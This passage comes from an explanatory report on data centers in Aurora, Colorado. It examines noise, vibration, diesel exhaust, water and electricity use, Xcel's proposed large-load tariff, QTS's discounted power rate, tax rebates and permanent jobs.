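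Another scale, dB(C), counts low frequencies almost fully. Weld County, north of Aurora, set a limit of 65 dB(C) at the property line, though the Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear whether that is the right level. The limit may be too lenient, because people at Great Oak still found the noise a problem at lower levels. Residents' averages there were about 60 to 63 dB(C) after Amazon replaced the fans, and Nelson's later comparison gives levels of 53 and 58 dB(C).

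Nelson warned that a much lower limit could make places without a data center problem appear to break the rules, because traffic also produces low frequencies. Aurora could instead limit the tones themselves, using a detailed frequency analysis, but that would need better equipment and trained staff.

Vibration can reach a house through the ground, and low-frequency sound in the air can also rattle light walls and ceilings. During the Georgia generator test, the sound at all three positions was loud enough to cause moderately noticeable vibration in light structures, although construction may have contributed. At Great Oak, Nelson didn't expect people to feel any vibration. Generators may therefore deserve more attention than cooling in a vibration rule.

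The February proposal in Illinois called for monitors every 500 feet along property lines within 1,000 feet of homes. It also required mounts that isolate equipment from the ground, which would reduce the vibration leaving the site.

### Diesel exhaust

Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can worsen asthma and increase the risk of heart disease. The risk to neighbors depends on how many generators run, how long they run, how clean their engines are and where the wind carries the exhaust. Exhaust generally disperses with distance, but the 6-decibel rule for sound can't be used to estimate how much pollution reaches a home.

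Colorado's health department requires permits for the generators. QTS vice president Michael Grassmick told the June town hall that operators must report generator use to the state and that QTS faces limits on how often and how long it can run them, according to Sentinel Colorado. These controls limit emissions at the source but don't measure how much pollution reaches the nearest homes.

The Illinois proposal required engines to meet the Tier 4 Final standard, which it describes as the cleanest available for diesel, and limited tests to weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Daytime testing helps people sleep but could expose children at a nearby school, which is one reason the city also applied its distances to schools.

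The Federation of American Scientists wants Colorado to monitor air continuously at the edge of data center sites that have at least 10 megawatts of capacity and are within three miles of homes, schools or farmland. Monitors could show whether and how much pollution rises during generator tests. They could also reveal heavy generator use during a long outage, when many generators run together.

With a single monitor beside a highway, the city couldn't easily distinguish truck exhaust from generator exhaust. Near E-470, it would learn more from monitors upwind and downwind of a site, readings from before the site opened, and a log of generator tests. Short-term readings would matter too, since a monthly average could hide a brief spike.

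### Health and home prices

Studies link road, rail and aircraft noise to annoyance and disturbed sleep. Low-frequency noise is consistently linked to annoyance, but the evidence that it disturbs sleep is weaker. Bray and Dominici searched for studies on the health of people living near data centers and found none.

People living near data centers have reported headaches, nausea, vertigo, poor sleep and high blood pressure, according to EESI. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how common the symptoms are or whether data centers caused them. A useful study would compare people with different measured exposures and account for traffic, income and housing quality.

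Annoyance also depends on more than volume. People tend to mind noise more when they think the decision to allow it was unfair. Nelson thought Great Oak residents had learned to pick out the data center's sound when it was louder and still noticed it after it became quieter. In Aurora, where residents feel the city let them down over Trident, a data center might bother people at noise levels they would accept from a highway.

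The effect on home prices is even less clear. Residents brought up property values at the December meeting, but The Denver Focal's account cites no sales data. An Oklahoma bill would have regulators study property values within three miles of data centers. Such a study would need to compare sales before and after a project, because land near industrial sites, highways and airports may already be cheaper. If buyers expect noise, prices could change as soon as a data center is proposed, so a study that starts when it opens could miss part of the effect.

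## Water, electricity and tax revenue

A setback can make a data center quieter for its neighbors, but it doesn't reduce the building's water or electricity use. According to Aurora's figures, the city's data centers use very little water. They use a lot of electricity, and state regulators largely determine whether other customers help pay for it. The tax revenue is harder to judge because the city manager didn't say what period the main figure covers.

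### How much water the nine sites use

City officials said at the June 2026 town hall that Aurora's nine data centers together account for 0.3% of its annual water demand, Sentinel Colorado reported. Aurora Water put the average site's use at around 500,000 gallons a month. The newspaper doesn't say which year either figure covers.

The two figures are consistent. Nine sites using 500,000 gallons a month each would use 54 million gallons a year. If that is 0.3% of the total, Aurora uses about 18 billion gallons a year, or roughly 120 gallons per resident per day, which is plausible for homes, businesses and lawns combined.

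Aurora Water says an average data center uses about as much water as 330 people use indoors. The utility also compared data centers to golf courses, which it said use an average of 1 million gallons a day. That comparison may understate data centers' relative water use, since golf courses in Colorado need much less water in winter.

Most of the data centers' water goes to outdoor irrigation, according to Aurora Water's Marshall Brown. To save water, Wiles was then considering removing the landscaping requirements for data centers. But both August resolutions included a request for landscape buffers, which could increase water use unless the plants need little irrigation.

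The Center Square gave a much higher estimate, 1 million to 5 million gallons a day, for a large data center like the one under construction in Aurora. It took the range from a Florida association of water and pollution control operators. Even the low end is more than six times what Aurora's nine sites use together. The estimate probably applies to data centers with evaporative cooling, which QTS doesn't use.

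### Why less water can mean more electricity

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. With evaporative cooling, water carries that heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 liters of water. Operators also drain and replace some of the remaining water to keep minerals from building up.

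Closed-loop cooling circulates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor equipment. Fans can remove the heat when the air outside is cool enough, but in hot weather the system often needs compressors, which use a lot of electricity. Michael Grassmick of QTS told the town hall that the less water a data center needs, the more energy it uses. QTS's two Aurora data centers have 300,000 gallons in their cooling system, which seems to be the amount in circulation, not a monthly total.

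Some of the water savings may also be lost at power plants, because many coal and gas plants evaporate water for cooling. Xcel still uses both fuels, although it reports on its website that about 47% of its energy is renewable. The plants' water wouldn't necessarily come from Aurora's supply.

Aurora's rules for large water users matter a lot for a site as large as QTS's. The Federation of American Scientists puts average data center water use at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 177-megawatt campus running nonstop would use about 737 million gallons a year, around 4% of Aurora's water demand and nearly 14 times what the nine existing sites use.

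The low total water use of Aurora's data centers is evidence that the city's water rules work. Those rules had kept out new sites that rely heavily on evaporative cooling even before the council voted in September to ban it. Data centers elsewhere can need far more water. CoreSite's 60-megawatt project in Denver has a reported maximum of 805,000 gallons a day, more than an average Aurora site uses in a month.

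Arvin Martinez's worry about the water supply is hard to support if a new site uses closed-loop cooling. If the five data centers in the city's development process in June each used as much water as the current average, data centers' share of water demand would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Larger sites with more landscaping could use more.

### How much electricity QTS could use

The Colorado Sun (2023) reported that the QTS campus had a planned capacity of 177 megawatts and would have a peak load of 160 megawatts once complete. If the campus ran at full capacity all year (8,760 hours), it would use 1,550,520 megawatt-hours. The average Colorado household used 8,302 kilowatt-hours, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours, according to a 2023 estimate cited by the Federation of American Scientists.

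| Average load over a year | Annual electricity | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|
| 177 MW, the planned capacity | 1.55 million MWh | 187,000 |
| 160 MW, the projected peak | 1.40 million MWh | 169,000 |
| 88.5 MW, half of capacity | 0.78 million MWh | 93,000 |

Aurora has about 165,000 households, assuming the state's average household size. At full capacity, QTS would therefore use more electricity than all the homes in the city.

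The real load is lower, because QTS expected to take ten years to fill its four buildings, and even a full data center doesn't run every machine at its maximum all year. But the campus may outgrow its original plan. QTS said in June that it planned to draw up to 200 megawatts for its Colorado data centers over the next five years.

The Colorado Renewable Energy Society opposes discounts for data centers. Its testimony to state lawmakers, *HB25-1177* (2025), compares QTS's use to that of about 32,000 homes. That number of homes is almost certainly too low, because each would have to use nearly six times the state average for the comparison to be right.

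Reports also differ on whether QTS will be Xcel's largest customer. The Colorado Sun said in an undated article that it would be. An Xcel representative said at the town hall that the Evraz steel mill in Pueblo can draw 240 megawatts, well above QTS's planned capacity. Both could be right, because a data center with a lower peak than the mill can use more energy over a year if it runs more steadily.

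### The estimate for five hyperscale sites

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that five hyperscale data centers proposed or under construction in Colorado could use as much electricity as 84% of the state's 2.48 million households. The sites have a combined capacity of 1,977 megawatts. Running nonstop, they would use 17.3 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 2.09 million households.

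The arithmetic is right, but the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that companies build all five sites and run them at full capacity every hour, which the federation acknowledges may not happen. At an average load of 60%, the sites would still use as much electricity as about half the state's households.

Developers also drop many projects before they connect to the grid. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that in one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests to Xcel for a total of 4,000 megawatts. More than a dozen new prospects asked for 3,500 megawatts in the same period.

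The federation's water estimate is less useful for Aurora, because the city's rules would keep out a new site that relied on evaporative cooling. The federation estimates that the five sites could use as much water as all the households in Fort Collins and Grand Junction combined, assuming each site uses 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. But it also notes that two data centers in Colorado Springs are working toward using no water.

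### Who pays for lines and power plants

Utilities normally recover the cost of new power plants and transmission lines, plus a return on their investment, through customers' bills. If Xcel builds for data centers that pay too little or never open, households may have to cover part of the cost. But a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve can help keep other bills down by contributing to the fixed costs of the grid.

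Xcel and Aurora Water officials told the town hall that data centers don't affect household bills, and Sentinel Colorado explained that people pay only for what they use. That doesn't address the main concern, which is that the price of each kilowatt-hour could rise. Xcel attributed its recently proposed increases to maintenance, renewable energy, protection against extreme weather and growing demand from other customers.

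Xcel says data centers pay for their distribution systems and any transmission infrastructure needed to serve them, and keep paying for maintenance after Xcel takes ownership. QTS's high-voltage lines cost $28 million. But data centers also depend on power plants and long-distance lines that serve everyone, and QTS's contribution to those was more controversial.

In 2023, Xcel proposed a confidential discounted rate that would have exempted QTS from a charge for transmission investments and another for power Xcel buys to meet peak demand. Erin O'Neill, the chief economist at the state's Public Utilities Commission, argued that QTS should pay both. The state's consumer advocate called the discount an "excessive subsidy" that would probably leave other customers paying some of QTS's costs. The advocate recommended a 15% discount for five years and 10% for the next five.

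Regulators approved a discounted rate for QTS in June 2024, according to the Colorado Renewable Energy Society. It's unclear whether they kept both exemptions. The group estimated that QTS would save at least $47 million a year, assuming a constant load of 177 megawatts and a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The actual discount is confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimate. At half that load, the saving would be about $23 million a year.

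Xcel's claim that data centers pay their own way, reported by Harford, is therefore doubtful for QTS. It could be more accurate for future data centers if regulators adopt stricter terms.

### What regulators have decided

The Colorado Public Utilities Commission was concerned that data centers could drive up rates, so it ordered Xcel to write a special tariff for large customers. Xcel filed its proposal on 2 April 2026. The proposal covers new or expanded loads of 50 megawatts or more. It may also apply to new customers between 20 and 50 megawatts, according to the commission's *Xcel Energy Proposes "Large Load Tariff"*.

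A data center would have to sign a 15-year contract and pay for 80% of its contracted power, even if it used less. It would also have to provide a deposit worth six months of operations and pay for the new generation and transmission lines it needs. If it left early, it would owe the minimum monthly bills for the rest of the contract.

These terms would protect households much better than a company's promise to cover its own costs. They may not remove the risk entirely, because power plants and transmission lines can last much longer than 15 years. If a data center closed after its contract ended, other customers could still be paying for equipment that Xcel built to serve it.

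Xcel's tariff was still a proposal in June, when the Colorado Public Utilities Commission issued its *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026). The commission had suspended the tariff's planned May start date and wanted hearings to finish by 28 October. The Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate listed a public comment session for 20 October. It's unclear whether the commission has ruled since.

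Denver, Boulder, Google and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, joined the case. Aurora was not among the parties in June. Aurora has no authority over Xcel's rates, but it could have asked to take part.

The state's consumer advocate, which had criticized QTS's discount, called the new proposal "a good framework." Two energy nonprofits, the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project and Rewiring America, wanted the strongest possible protections for households, according to Earthjustice's *Public Interest Groups Seek Intervention in Xcel Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*.

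Xcel asked regulators to let it add as much as 14,000 megawatts of generation, which would have cost $22 billion. They were worried about overbuilding for data centers that might never open, and approved about 6,000 megawatts. They also noted that Xcel was unwilling to share the financial risk if the expected customers didn't arrive, according to an undated article in The Colorado Sun.

### The two state bills

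House Bill 26-1030 was the only one of the two state bills that failed in 2026 to offer tax breaks. To qualify, a company would have had to invest at least $250 million and create at least 10 permanent jobs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Supporters said the bill would also let utilities plan for large new customers while protecting other customers from extra costs.

Senate Bill 26-102 would have required large data centers to use electricity from new renewable sources, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers*. New sources matter because a data center that buys power from an existing wind farm may leave other customers using more coal or gas. Industry opponents called the bill a major obstacle to investment.

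Industry leaders told the newspaper that Colorado's lack of incentives is a big reason none of the eight data center developers based in the state were investing there. Thirty-seven other states offer incentives. But Denver-based CoreSite was building a data center in Denver, according to the same article, so the claim is at least exaggerated.

Colorado still has no statewide tax break for data centers, and Aurora's sites can keep using Xcel's ordinary mix of power. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* suggested lawmakers might try again in 2027. Phil Weiser, the Democratic nominee for governor in 2026, opposed a statewide ban but wanted public reporting of water and energy use and protections for utility customers.

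### How much tax data centers pay

Three figures appear in the debate over revenue, but they measure different things and can't simply be added or subtracted.

| Amount | What it measures | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $24 million | Revenue from data centers | Not given | City Manager Jason Batchelor, August 2026 |
| $4.55 million | Property tax from the QTS site | 2026 | Property records cited by Sentinel Colorado |
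| Up to about $19 million | QTS's sales and use tax rebate | Not given | 9News, cited by Sentinel Colorado |

Batchelor's figure of $24 million works out to about $60 per resident a year if data centers bring it in annually, but only $2 if it is spread over 30 years. Sentinel Colorado wrote that data centers "have generated" the money, which sounds more like a running total than an annual amount.

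QTS's property tax figure is easier to interpret because it covers a single year. But the city doesn't receive all of the money, since property taxes also support schools and other local governments. The tax bill could rise as QTS finishes more buildings.

Data centers also pay sales and use tax on their equipment. Use tax applies to goods a company buys elsewhere without paying the local sales tax and uses in the city. Servers are expensive and companies replace them regularly, so these taxes can bring in money long after construction ends.

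Aurora agreed to rebate 40% to 60% of QTS's sales and use tax, up to about $19 million. QTS would reach that limit after paying roughly $32 million in tax with a 60% rebate, or $48 million with a 40% rebate. By then the city would have kept about $13 million to $29 million, and it would keep all of the tax after that. It's unclear how much of the rebate QTS has received or whether Batchelor's figure already subtracts it.

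Whether this was a good deal depends on whether QTS would have come without it. Yuriy Gorlov, of the Aurora Economic Development Council, told The Colorado Sun that the city and Arapahoe County offered tax breaks "to get them in the door." QTS told regulators that the discounted electricity rate was a "critical factor" in choosing Aurora, and that electricity makes up 40% of a data center's operating costs. QTS's account suggests the city's rebate may not have been decisive, although the company had an interest in persuading regulators that it needed the lower rate.

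### Permanent jobs

Data centers employ the most people during construction. The Colorado Renewable Energy Society said QTS would employ 80 workers at its $1 billion Aurora building. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 43 permanent jobs for a 100-megawatt site. Scaling that to 177 megawatts gives about 76 jobs, close to the QTS figure, though the federation says it doesn't know how quickly jobs increase with size.

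Eighty jobs is few for a campus that could use as much electricity as all of Aurora's homes, so the financial case for data centers depends mostly on taxes. Gorlov said they generate a lot of tax while needing few public services, which is plausible because a data center adds few residents who need schools, parks or libraries.

A smaller project in Parker, south of Aurora, received a rebate of similar size for fewer jobs. Douglas County approved an estimated $19 million over 35 years for a data center expected to create 16 jobs (Melito, 2026, *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center*). That is almost $1.2 million per job, or about $34,000 a year. QTS's rebate would be roughly $240,000 for each of its 80 jobs. These comparisons leave out the taxes the companies still pay, so they can't show whether either rebate loses money overall.

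### What the incentive ban would change

If the council gives final approval to the ban it advanced on 9 November, Aurora would keep all its sales and use tax from any data center that came without a rebate. It would lose revenue if a company chose another city because of the ban. It is unclear how large either effect would be, but a company that cares mainly about land and cheap power may come anyway.

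The ban would probably not affect the rebate Aurora has already promised QTS. It also couldn't stop a county from offering its own tax breaks or state regulators from approving a discounted electricity rate. Even if QTS's electricity discount is only half what the Colorado Renewable Energy Society estimates, it is worth more in one year than the city's entire rebate.

### What Microsoft might use and pay

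Published figures for Microsoft's Aurora project cover its land, the price and the size of the buildings, but it's unclear how much power or water the project would use, what taxes it would pay or how many people would work there permanently.

Rough estimates based on Microsoft's Georgia campus put power demand at about 100 megawatts for a single building and 380 for a full campus. Running nonstop, the building would use about as much electricity as 105,000 Colorado households, and the campus about as much as 400,000. Either would be large enough to fall under Xcel's proposed tariff, so the commission's decision on it could affect household bills more than anything Aurora's council does.

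Aurora's cooling rules would probably keep Microsoft's water use small compared with its electricity use. Tax revenue from Microsoft's project is harder to estimate using QTS as a guide. QTS's site is in Arapahoe County and Microsoft's is in Adams County, so property tax rates may differ and the money would go partly to different local governments. It's unclear whether Microsoft has asked Aurora for a rebate. Without one, the city would collect the full sales and use tax on the company's equipment.
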